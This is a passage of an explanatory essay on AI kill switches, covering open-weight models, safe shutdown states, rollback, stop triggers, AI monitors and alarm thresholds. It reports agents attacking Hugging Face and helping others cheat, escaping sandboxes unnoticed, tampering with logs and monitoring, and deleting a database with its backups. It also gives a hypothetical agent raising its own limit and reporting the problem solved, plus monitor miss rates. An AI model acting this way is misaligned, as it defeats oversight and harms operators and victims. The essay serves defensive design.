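Such a text probably would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. On their improvised message board, they did often obey words like HOLD and VETO from other agents, and they began signing messages cryptographically only after one agent accidentally impersonated another. But Hugging Face had no access to that board. AutoGuard works by persuading a model that its task is illegitimate, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already recognized the attack as unethical and outside their assignment. They took part anyway,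 largely to help the other agents cheat on the test.

### Models that anyone can download

OpenAI could eventually end the July incident because it controlled the models. Nobody has that control over an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the learned parameters so that anyone can download and run it. The user's requests never pass through the developer's servers, so the developer cannot refuse them or know who is running the model. Existing copies continue to work even if the developer removes the model from its website.

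People can also change the copies. One agent in KILLBENCH ran on a popular modified version of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The modification removed the model's tendency to refuse. The agent never refused a harmful task on its own, and it ignored the legal warning almost every time. AutoGuard still stopped it in 39 percent of runs, and the direct command stopped it in 36 percent. Removing a model's refusals evidently doesn't remove its tendency to follow text that looks like instructions, though someone who can modify the model could presumably train that out too.

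Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and co-author of the AI Kill Switch Act, said in August 2026 that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which he called "a difficult problem" (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He said that once a company has released such a model, people can change whatever they want in it, so there is little point in working with the company on a fix. He left open the possibility of including these models in an alert system later.

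Lieu's reason is sound, but the omission leaves a large gap. While under attack, Hugging Face could not rule out that the agents were running on an open-weight model. If they had been, there might have been no company to find on July 20.

Hugging Face also benefited from having an open-weight model available. When its staff tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It recommends that other defenders have such a model ready before they need one, though it added that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. Defenders may lose the use of a model during an emergency if someone else can switch it off or if its safeguards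 block their requests.

Whoever controls an open-weight agent's computer or accounts can still stop that copy, but not the other copies.

### Stopping every copy at once

Vermeer, the RAND scientist who told Hall that a local cutoff only requires unplugging a cable, considers a global cutoff close to impossible. The July incident was easier to stop because the agents, though active on several companies' systems, all depended on models that OpenAI was running, so OpenAI could halt them all. A system that had copied an open-weight model onto computers in many countries would have no single point where it could be shut off.

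Suppose an agent had made 100 copies of itself, and the authorities had a 99 percent chance of finding and stopping each one, independently of the others. Their chance of stopping all 100 would be only about 37 percent. With 1,000 copies, it would be about 1 in 23,000. If even one copy survived and could make new ones, the authorities would have to start again against a system that might be harder to find.

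A government could avoid the search by shutting down whole networks or power grids, but that would also cut off hospitals, banks and the people trying to coordinate the response. Other governments would have to shut theirs down at the same time. A copy stored on a disk could start running again when the power came back.

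## Safe states, unfinished work and restarting

Shutting down a power grid is an extreme case, but stopping a single agent can also do harm. An agent halted halfway through a job may leave things worse than if it had finished or never started. The designer of a stop therefore has to aim for a safe state, in which neither the halted system nor anything that depends on it does further harm.

Turning a machine off can be dangerous, as in a railway disaster that Perez recounts. On the evening of July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to keep up the pressure. That night the lead locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions.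 The air pressure leaked away, and the train began to roll just before 1 a.m. It derailed in the center of town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez points out that it doesn't define the term. A general definition wouldn't help an engineer much, since the safe state depends on what the agent was doing.

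### Three jobs stopped halfway

When the furniture wholesaler revoked its invoice agent's bank credential, two fraudulent payments were still waiting in the noon batch. Suppose the agent had also just sent $8,200 to an honest supplier. The bank accepted the payment, but the stop came before the agent could record the confirmation. The wholesaler's books still show the invoice as unpaid, so if a clerk or a restarted agent pays it, the supplier gets the money twice. The wholesaler reaches a safe state when no more money can go to an unverified account and it knows whether the bank has sent each payment, is holding it or never received it. It has to ask the bank, because the agent's records are out of date.

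Suppose another agent is moving 200,000 customer records to a new database, and someone halts it after 120,000. If the company's website reads from the new database, 80,000 customers' records are missing. If it reads from the old one, it misses any changes already made in the new one. The safe state is a single complete copy that every program uses.

Within one database this is fairly easy, because the software can group changes into a transaction that either takes effect completely or not at all. If a transaction is interrupted, the software undoes it. A large migration between two databases usually can't work that way. Engineers keep the old database in service until they have completed and checked the new one, then switch every program over together. A stop before the switch only delays the migration, but a stop during the switch is still dangerous, so it may be better to let those few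 seconds of work finish.

For an agent steering a forklift truck, the safe state depends on where the truck is and whether its load is raised. In an empty aisle, it can just brake. If it has a pallet raised four meters, it should also lower the load, and it shouldn't stop across a fire exit. Machinery standards that Perez cites distinguish an immediate cut of power from a controlled stop, in which the machine keeps its power until it has stopped moving. The controlled stop suits the forklift better, unless somebody is in front of it. A simple controller, separate from the agent, should carry out the stop.

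Some machines can't stop where they are. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, its order let planes already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing".

### Undoing what the agent has done

Mistakes are easiest to repair before they become final. Perez proposes that the law require a delay before some of an agent's instructions take irreversible effect, so that a bank holds a transfer before settling it, or a deleted file stays recoverable. He would make exceptions where the delay itself is dangerous. A two-hour hold on first payments to a new account would have let the wholesaler cancel all five fraudulent payments. Honest suppliers who had changed banks would have waited two hours for their money, which seems a minor drawback.

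Another approach is to save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state at particular moments, and return to one after a stop. This is not enough by itself, because restoring the agent doesn't reverse its effects on other systems, such as a bank's. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a restored agent can repeat actions it has already completed, including payments, because the checkpoint was saved before it took them.

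Ordinary payment software guards against duplicates by attaching a key to each request, so that the bank can recognize a repeat. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model writes the request afresh each time. A retry may therefore differ from the original request and fail to match its key. The wholesaler could avoid this by having ordinary code build the key from the supplier and invoice numbers, whatever the model writes.

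Wang and colleagues also had a language model analyze 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. Restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that a restored agent would carry out again. The errors typically began about a fifth of the way through a run and became visible much later, so the most recent checkpoint would often already contain the error. In most of these runs, the agents were trying to answer difficult questions, which changes little in the outside world. Restoring an agent that makes payments would presumably be enough even less often.

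A better rollback also restores the agent's environment. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns the agent's context and environment to the same checkpoint, but keeps a memory of the failed attempt for the agent to use. This works for files and programs that the operator controls. Effects elsewhere require compensating actions, which are new steps that offset the old ones. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes both the checkpoint and compensating actions in its definition of rollback, which it calls the most demanding of its six ways to intervene in a running agent.

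Database engineers have long used a method called a saga, in which each step of a long job has a compensating step prepared in advance. The wholesaler's version might look like this:

| What the agent did | Compensating step | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed a supplier's account number | Restore the old number | The supplier really had changed banks |
| Put a payment in the noon batch | Cancel it before noon | Nobody notices until the afternoon |
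| Sent a payment that has left the bank | Ask the receiving bank to return it | The criminal has withdrawn the money |
| Emailed a supplier to confirm payment | Send a correction | The supplier has already shipped goods |

Researchers have begun to apply sagas to agents, but there is little evidence of how well recovery works in practice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent memory, found that 27 of 435 works address recovery. None of those 27 works reports how often recovery succeeds, how much state is lost or what resources it uses.

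When no compensating step exists, a person has to take over and needs a list of what the agent finished, what is pending and what is uncertain. Kelly's *AI Agent Kill Switches* describes software that gives a killed run a different status from one that failed through an error. Other programs need to check for that status, because a program that waits only for "completed" or "failed" will wait forever if the agent is killed.

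### Shutting down in order

A refinery holds material that may be hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction. Perez explains that cutting the power or closing a valve without accounting for these conditions can cause the release that operators wanted to prevent. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order, using written procedures and automatic systems. Similarly, under US law, when a court halts a dangerous workplace operation, the people needed to stop it "in a safe and orderly manner" may stay.

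Order matters for software too. In the database migration, an engineer should first block customers from making changes, then let the agent finish its current batch, and only then halt it. If she halts the agent first, customers keep changing one copy while the other falls behind. But an orderly shutdown takes time, so when an agent is sending money to criminals, it makes sense to cut off its access to the bank at once and tidy up afterward. Someone should work out in advance which steps can't wait, because there will be little time to do it in an emergency.

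A stopped train creates a different problem because it obstructs the one behind it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, the rear guard of a train stopped on the line had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, placing detonators on the rail to warn the next driver. Agents that depend on each other need an equivalent warning. If the wholesaler's invoice agent stops and nobody tells the agent that orders stock, that agent may keep ordering from suppliers who are no longer being paid.

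People who ask for a stop also need a response. On current trains, an alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver without applying the brakes, so the driver can continue to a platform where passengers can get off safely. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. It worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers that. They saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen climbed out onto the track.

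### When a firm or a hospital loses its model

NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a law firm's article about Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June, gives the hypothetical example of an accountancy practice that uses an agent to enter new clients' details, run compliance checks and send out contracts. The practice might tolerate losing the agent for a few days, but losing it for months could be disastrous. The contract with Anthropic probably won't help, because the standard terms let Anthropic suspend a service that it can't legally provide. The terms also disclaim liability for the customer's losses. Running the model in a British data center doesn't help either, because the provider can still shut it off remotely.

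For hospitals and utilities, even an interruption of a few days may be too long. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't immediately restore the water supply, because the plants take days to recover. He proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities have a legal duty to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorizing payments. This is more realistic than requiring full service, but even a minimum service needs staff who still know how to do the work.

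Dependence also makes people slower to use the switch. If the wholesaler still has clerks who can pay invoices, a false stop costs it some overtime. If it has laid them off, the same stop could leave suppliers unpaid for a week. The financial controller will then want much stronger evidence before she orders one, so a dangerous agent would run for longer. Spending on a fallback therefore also makes the kill switch more effective, because people will be readier to use it.

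In October 2026, when several kill-switch bills were before Congress, the trade outlet IT Pro published *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026). The article warned that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and advised organizations to have a plan ready. NEPIC's article suggests that such a plan include another AI provider, older technology, manual workarounds and off-site backups.

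These fallbacks protect against different failures. The article also recommends older models, on the grounds that governments are less likely to order their withdrawal. An older model from the same provider won't help if the provider cuts off the customer entirely. A second provider covers that case, but its model may handle the same instructions and tools differently, so the company has to test it beforehand. Neither helps if the fault is in the supplier records, since the replacement would pay the same criminals. Manual work avoids this only if the clerks check the account numbers against an older copy of the records.

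Switching can also take far longer than an emergency allows. Built In's *Your AI Vendor Could Disappear Tomorrow. Is Your Team Ready?* describes Pentagon contractors spending months rebuilding what they had lost along with a single AI vendor.

### What to keep, and when to restart

Investigators need the logs of what the agent did, the state it was in and the exact version of the model. Perez warns that cutting the power can destroy or corrupt the logs, so the operator should copy them continuously to somewhere the agent can't change them. The agent's state includes the text the model was working from, its stored memory and its unfinished tasks. In the wholesaler's case, it would show that the agent had accepted the forged notices. With the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, investigators can run the same model again even if the provider has since replaced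 it. Anyone else who obtains the weights can also restart the model, so the preserved copy needs to be offline and under guard.

Revoking an agent's credentials before ending its process stops the payments but leaves its memory intact, so an engineer can copy the memory before shutting the agent down. NHIMG's *What breaks when organisations use a kill switch for AI agent governance?* likewise recommends storing the state of the work separately from the agent's authority to act, so that the work can resume safely.

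Aviation has a well-developed practice for restarts. US regulators lifted the 737 MAX grounding in November 2020, twenty months after imposing it, once they had specified the corrective actions every aircraft needed before flying again. The return also required new software and pilot training. Perez notes that the grounding order set no date for the return and made it depend on proof that the risk was gone, not on finishing the accident investigation. No AI law he surveyed specifies who may authorize a return to service or what evidence they need. Anthropic did, however, bring Fable 5 back in stages after training a filter against the flaw the government had cited.

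The wholesaler can follow the same approach. It should phone each of the nine suppliers on a number it already had, correct the records and match every payment against the bank's list. It should then change the agent's permissions so that only a person can approve new bank details, and run the forged notices through a test copy to check that the change works. The agent can then restart with a low payment limit. If nobody can explain why an agent did something harmful, restarting it is still defensible when the new restrictions make the same harm impossible. The lack of further incidents while the agent was switched off is poor evidence that it is safe to restart.

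In OpenAI's July incident, the company closed the server that its agents were using to exchange messages, then resumed its tests without establishing that the agents couldn't open another channel. Agents in the resumed tests soon found one and went on to attack Hugging Face.

### Practicing the stop

Most security controls run all day, so somebody soon notices when one breaks. Kelly, whose company sells agent-control software, argues that a kill switch can fail silently because people rarely use it, like a backup that nobody has tried to restore. For example, an update may change how the system registers sub-agents, so that the stop command no longer finds them. A keep-alive signal is less likely to fail silently, because it runs constantly and a fault usually causes a false stop.

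People get out of practice too. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system* distinguishes real fallback, in which staff have practiced working without the AI while their leaders watched, from a plan that assumes "we'll just switch to manual". A company can use simple arithmetic to check whether it has enough trained staff. The wholesaler's agent pays 300 invoices a day. At three minutes each, those would take 15 hours to process by hand, so the company needs two trained clerks available on the day of the emergency.

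A useful drill would test everything from the first payment to the restart. The wholesaler could send its agent nine forged notices, with the bank's cooperation and accounts it controls, and measure the time from the first payment to the last one the bank accepts. It should try the revoked credential to confirm that it fails, and look for sub-agents and scheduled jobs still running. It should also run the drill with the financial controller out of reach. The clerks should then do a day's work from the saved records, and the restart should include a check that nothing gets paid twice. PwC's *Rising to the AI resilience challenge* also recommends rehearsing the loss of an outside service, which here would mean blocking access to the model.

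Running all this on a copy of the system is safer, but the copy may lack the forgotten password or old scheduled job that would defeat the real stop. So the wholesaler should also occasionally stop the real agent, on a quiet day when the clerks are ready to take over.

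## The signals that trip a switch

Somebody chooses when to stop the system in a drill, but in an emergency the timing depends on a trigger, the event, signal or judgment that sets off the stop. The wholesaler's trigger was a count of payments to new accounts, and it worked because the fraud produced such payments. Other kinds of trouble need other triggers, each of which misses some cases.

| Trigger | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses | Rough speed |
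| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard limit | A running count of money, actions or deletions | A stop when the count passes the limit | Harm below the limit, or of a kind nobody counts | Under a second |
| Forbidden action | Each action the agent requests | A refusal, a stop or both | Harm done through permitted actions | Under a second, before the action |
| Departure from normal | The agent's past and present activity | A score for how unusual the activity is | Harm that resembles routine work | Seconds to hours |
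| Second model | The agent's actions, its written reasoning or both | A flag or a suspicion score | Whatever the record omits or the model misjudges | Seconds to minutes, or long afterward |
| Outside report | A complaint from a victim, customer or researcher | A claim that somebody has to check | Harm that outsiders haven't noticed or can't trace | Hours to months |
| A person's judgment | Alerts, logs and knowledge of the business | A decision | Whatever nobody shows the person | Minutes to hours |

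### Limits, forbidden actions and unusual behavior

A hard limit is the easiest trigger to build, because ordinary code can keep a count and compare it with the limit. The hard part is choosing what to count. If the code enforces a limit of twenty deletions a minute by counting commands, a single command that erases an entire database counts as one deletion and stays under the limit.

A switch can trip when an agent requests a forbidden action, such as deleting a backup or creating an administrator account. Software can compare each request with a list of forbidden actions before carrying it out, so this trigger can prevent an action instead of reacting to it. Refusing one request leaves the agent free to try something else, so its owner also has to decide which requests should halt it. The list doesn't help when permitted actions cause the harm. Updating account numbers was part of the invoice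 agent's job, for example, so a list of forbidden actions would not have stopped it from overwriting nine of them.

A statistical trigger compares the agent's behavior with its own history. The wholesaler's agent makes about three payments to new accounts in an eight-hour day. If these payments arrived independently, five or more would fall in a given hour only about once in 22,000 hours, or once in eleven years of working days, so an hour with five would look very suspicious. But the payments aren't independent. When two banks merge, a dozen suppliers may get new account numbers in the same week, and the trigger could fire without any fraud. It can also miss a real problem if the agent was already misbehaving when the company collected the history, because the misbehavior then counts as normal.

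### Nine seconds

Bill McDermott, the chief executive of ServiceNow, told a Las Vegas conference in May 2026 about an agent that had deleted a company's entire production database in nine seconds (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds*, Fortune). The agent hit a credential error, gained elevated permissions and erased the customer records, the reservations and every backup. No attacker was involved. McDermott was promoting a product for controlling agents and gave few details, so his story shows how fast an agent can do damage better than it explains what went wrong.

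Nobody could have stopped that deletion by hand. If an alert had appeared after one second, someone would have had eight seconds to notice it, understand it and find the button. ServiceNow's president, Amit Zavery, demonstrated his company's own button at the same event, with a simulated alert about a hidden instruction telling an agent to charge one dollar for shipping. That sort of fault loses money gradually, so a person has time to act. In the case of the deleted database, a rule against deleting backups, enforced before the command ran, could have saved at least the backups, and so could a credential that didn't permit the agent to delete them.

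A person can be the trigger only if detecting the problem, deciding what to do and carrying out the stop together take less time than the harm does. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), published by the evaluation group METR, links to a case at OpenAI with real times for these steps. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI killed the run two and a half hours after that. An agent that needs nine seconds to erase a database could erase a hundred in the first 15 minutes. A company with fewer staff and no automated monitor would presumably take longer than OpenAI did.

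People are much more useful when the agent has to wait for them. If the company had required someone's approval for any command that deletes a backup, it wouldn't have mattered whether that person took a minute or an hour to answer. Requiring approval for everything would defeat the purpose of having an agent, so approval makes sense only for rare and drastic actions.

Even without a rule, a clerk who knows the wholesaler's suppliers might find it odd that nine of them changed banks on the same morning. But people misjudge what they see. OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and advised against stopping the run. Nitzberg makes a related point to Hall, that people may have to decide on a stop before they have all the information.

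Some of the missing information may be outside the company. A supplier that phones to ask why its money hasn't arrived knows something the wholesaler's payment log doesn't show. Perez usefully separates the question of whose knowledge counts from the question of who may order a stop. The supplier shouldn't be able to halt the agent, because then anyone could halt it with a phone call. But somebody at the wholesaler should have the job of taking such calls and checking them against the bank's records the same day.

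### Using one model to watch another

Rules work poorly when the same action can be harmless or harmful depending on its purpose, so many companies have a second language model review what the agent does. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, calls this practice typical. According to monika_j and Hobbhahn's *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026), such monitors are now the main way AI companies oversee their own agents.

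A monitor can examine several kinds of evidence. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, lists the agent's actions, the reasoning text it produces while working, its messages to other agents, and the activity inside the model. A customer who rents a model over the internet can usually record the actions, but only someone with access to the model itself can examine its internal activity.

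The reasoning text, or chain of thought, may reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, while a record of actions shows only what the agent has done or is about to do. The invoice agent's reasoning would not have exposed the fraud, though, because the agent believed the forged notices. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in monitoring this text but warns that such monitoring misses some misbehavior and may become less useful as developers change how they build models.

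Whether a monitor can trigger a stop in time also depends on when it runs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates asynchronous monitoring, which reviews activity without delaying it, from blocking interventions such as classifiers that can stop an action. Asynchronous review is fine for slow problems, but for anything like the nine-second deletion, the check has to finish before the command runs. Having a large model read every step first would slow the agent considerably, so a sensible compromise is to make the agent wait only before actions that would be hard to reverse.

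### How monitors perform in staged tests

AISI published a study in November 2026 that tested a monitor against attacks of varying difficulty. The monitor, a retired system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, read the complete record, including the reasoning, of a weaker agent that was secretly carrying out a harmful task while doing routine cloud-computing jobs. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* that the monitor missed between 0.2 and 22.7 percent of successful harmful actions, depending on how much work the researchers had put into preparing the attacks. A company that tested only the easiest attacks would have concluded that its monitor was almost perfect.

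The study covered one monitor and one agent, so neither figure is a general miss rate. In real use, the agent is usually at least as capable as the monitor, which probably makes detection harder. A miss rate is also hard to interpret without the matching false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flagged every record would miss nothing.

In December, AISI reported that newer models are becoming harder to monitor. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes a test in which models tried to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach. The monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The newest model tested, code-named DERWENT, did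 so in 32 percent. AISI didn't disclose its developer.

The 45 percent excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. It escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI was also testing a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex operations, so the result is a warning about simple escapes from weak sandboxes. A company can partly address these by building better sandboxes.

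The same research suggests that written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what a model is doing. AISI gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write out their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can do more without writing leaves less for a monitor to read. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The finding doesn't show how often models do this without being told.

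Developers have reported similar changes. Google DeepMind acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes part of the problem to ordinary progress, because base models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and some kinds of training give models more control over what they write. OpenAI calls its measures of these abilities imperfect proxies, but it expects its models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

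In May, AISI concluded that existing oversight techniques largely worked well but depended on properties of current models that might not last. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of those properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against behavior that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. A company that uses a model to trigger its kill switch should therefore retest that model whenever it upgrades the agent, since the hit rate measured before the upgrade may no longer apply.

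Another weakness of tests is that models often notice them. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. A monitor's hit rate in a staged test may therefore be higher or lower than its hit rate in real use.

### What real logs and inspections add

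Real logs avoid that problem, but nobody knows in advance how many emergencies they contain. After Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, for similar cases (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about one in 52, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

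Almost none of the first scan's flags led to an incident, though they weren't exactly false alarms, since a flagged transcript may well have contained a web address. An operator who halted an agent at every such flag would have got very little work out of it. The search also doesn't give a hit rate, because its count leaves out any incident that both stages missed.

An earlier, smaller search had already missed an incident. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of runs that it believed could have reached the internet and found three incidents. It had overlooked another set of transcripts from runs with internet access, so the scan didn't include them. In August, it found a fourth incident in that set. The incident dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

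monika_j and Hobbhahn accordingly treat coverage, meaning whether monitors run everywhere that agents do, as a separate claim from whether a monitor would recognize trouble. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, investigated coverage from inside the company. From July 21 to August 11, they had access to OpenAI's code and to the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They also examined whether agents could disable the monitoring, and found several new vulnerabilities.

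Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives METR and Redwood's estimate that the monitoring covered roughly 75 to 94 percent of internal agent traffic as of July 21, when OpenAI was already expanding the system. If a monitor recognized 90 percent of the emergencies it read, and emergencies were equally common in the traffic it didn't read, it would catch between 68 and 85 percent of them overall. OpenAI says it has since patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

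METR has also raised doubts about Anthropic's monitoring. In an exercise earlier in 2026, Rein found cloud jobs at Anthropic that ran outside its monitoring, but he also found that models were still too bad at key steps of a rogue operation to do meaningful damage (80,000 Hours, *Landmark new METR report*, 2026). In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misbehavior was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

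This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions. The review's reasoning matters for kill switches because a company with poor triggers can still go a year without a catastrophe if its agents aren't capable enough to cause one. A quiet year is therefore weak evidence that the triggers will work with the next model.

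### Keeping the trigger out of the agent's reach

All these measurements are valid only if the agent can't change the trigger. Suppose the wholesaler keeps its limit of five payments an hour in a settings file that the invoice agent has permission to edit. After a few false stops, a manager tells the agent to fix whatever keeps interrupting payments. The agent does as asked, raising the limit to fifty and reporting the problem solved. When the forged notices arrive, the switch still works and the monitor still counts correctly, but all the fraudulent payments go out.

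Kahana, the research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that a company has to settle its response before an incident begins, and that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system". So who writes the policy matters as much as who can press the button. If the agent can write the policy, the agent decides what counts as an emergency, and the company hasn't settled its own response in advance.

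Both the rule and the evidence it relies on need protection from the agent. Rein argues that companies should treat an agent's transcripts and other outputs as untrusted, and should protect the systems that record them as critical security infrastructure. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to tamper with records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents' reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully altered it. The wholesaler is better protected because its monitor reads the bank's log, which the agent can't edit.

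The alarm also has to reach the switch by a route that the agent doesn't control. If the monitor emails its warning to the mailbox that the invoice agent manages, the agent may file the warning with the invoices.

An agent can still help design a trigger. It can suggest a better limit or point out that a rule causes too many false stops, as long as a person approves the change and applies it through an account the agent can't use. The same restriction has to apply to the company's other agents. Otherwise, a coding agent that maintains the monitoring program could change the invoice agent's trigger.

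## Setting the threshold: false alarms and missed emergencies

Even when an agent can't tamper with its trigger, somebody has to decide how sensitive the trigger should be. The wholesaler's limit of five payments an hour was a reasonable guess. To improve on it, the company needs to estimate how often each possible limit would lead to a false stop or a missed emergency, and what those mistakes would cost.

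### Hit rates and false-alarm rates

Suppose a monitor gives each of an agent's runs a suspicion score. Dangerous runs tend to score higher than harmless ones, but their scores overlap because a harmless run can look odd and a dangerous one can look routine. Signal detection theory grew partly out of the work of radar engineers, who had the same problem because aircraft and random noise could produce similar blips.

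The company chooses a threshold and stops every run that scores above it. The hit rate is the share of dangerous runs it stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs it stops. Suppose harmless runs score 20 on average and dangerous runs 50, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A better monitor might give harmless runs the same scores but dangerous ones an average of 70.

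| Stop runs that score above | False-alarm rate, either monitor | Hit rate, first monitor | Hit rate, better monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 16% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 40 | 2.3% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 0.13% | 50% | 98% |

Raising the first monitor's threshold from 30 to 50 gets rid of nearly all the false alarms, but the company then misses half of the dangerous runs. Moving the threshold always reduces one error by increasing the other, so reducing both requires a better signal. The better monitor catches 98 percent of dangerous runs at a threshold of 50 because its scores for dangerous and harmless runs overlap less.

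Statisticians plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate, with one point for each possible threshold, and call the result a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold moves the company to a different point on the same curve, while improving the monitor raises the hit rate at every false-alarm rate.

Anthropic has published figures on the trade-off between false alarms and misses in Claude Code, its programming agent, which has an "auto mode" where a classifier decides which commands to block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents the mode as a remedy for users who get tired of approving every command. According to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarized the results, the classifier's first stage blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary commands and missed 6.6 percent of overreaching ones. The full system blocked only 0.4 percent of ordinary commands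 but missed 17 percent of overreaching ones. Most programmers would probably accept that trade, since the first stage alone would block about one ordinary command in twelve. But Anthropic had only 52 real examples of overreach, so the miss rates are rough.

Researchers often summarize the whole ROC curve as the area under it, which equals the chance that a random dangerous run scores higher than a random harmless one. A monitor can do well on this measure and still be useless as a trigger. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads, to test a monitor that reads a model's internal activity. The area was 0.92 out of a possible 1, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5 percent of cases, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack. (The sample fell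 slightly short of the minimum of 40 such cases that Gao had set in advance.) The area averages over all thresholds, including ones that would halt half of all harmless runs, but a kill switch usually has to use a threshold that halts very few of them.

### When a stop is worth its cost

Let F be the harm from a false stop, such as lost work, overtime and the trouble of restarting. Let M be the harm from a missed stop that a timely stop would have prevented, minus the harm the stop itself would have caused.

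The threshold should reflect only the losses that stopping the agent can prevent. If an agent has already deleted the database when the alarm sounds, stopping it does not prevent that loss, however large. Interrupting an agent can also spoil work that was going well. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) estimates that even perfect prediction of which runs will fail would improve results by at most 4 to 8 percentage points, because correcting an agent midway has its own drawbacks.

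Suppose that, given everything the monitor has seen, the probability of an emergency is p. If the company stops the agent, the stop is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. If the company lets the agent continue, the expected cost is pM. Stopping is cheaper when

(1 − p)F < pM.

Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), so the company should stop the agent when

p > F/(F + M).

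If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is a 50 percent chance of harm. If a false stop costs $50 and a missed one costs $100,000, the threshold is about 1 in 2,000, so the company should halt even an agent that is 99.9 percent likely to be harmless. The same formula works for any choice between two errors. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses it to decide when a donated kidney should leave the usual order of allocation. In that example, one routing error is twice as bad as the other, so the threshold is two thirds.

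The rule can also favor leaving a failing system alone. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied monitors that halt a simulated robot arm when it seems about to fail a task. They assumed that resetting the arm was equivalent to ten typical successful attempts. A failing attempt only wasted time, so stopping it early saved the equivalent of less than a quarter of a reset. On those figures, stopping an attempt was worthwhile only if it was more than 80 percent likely to fail.

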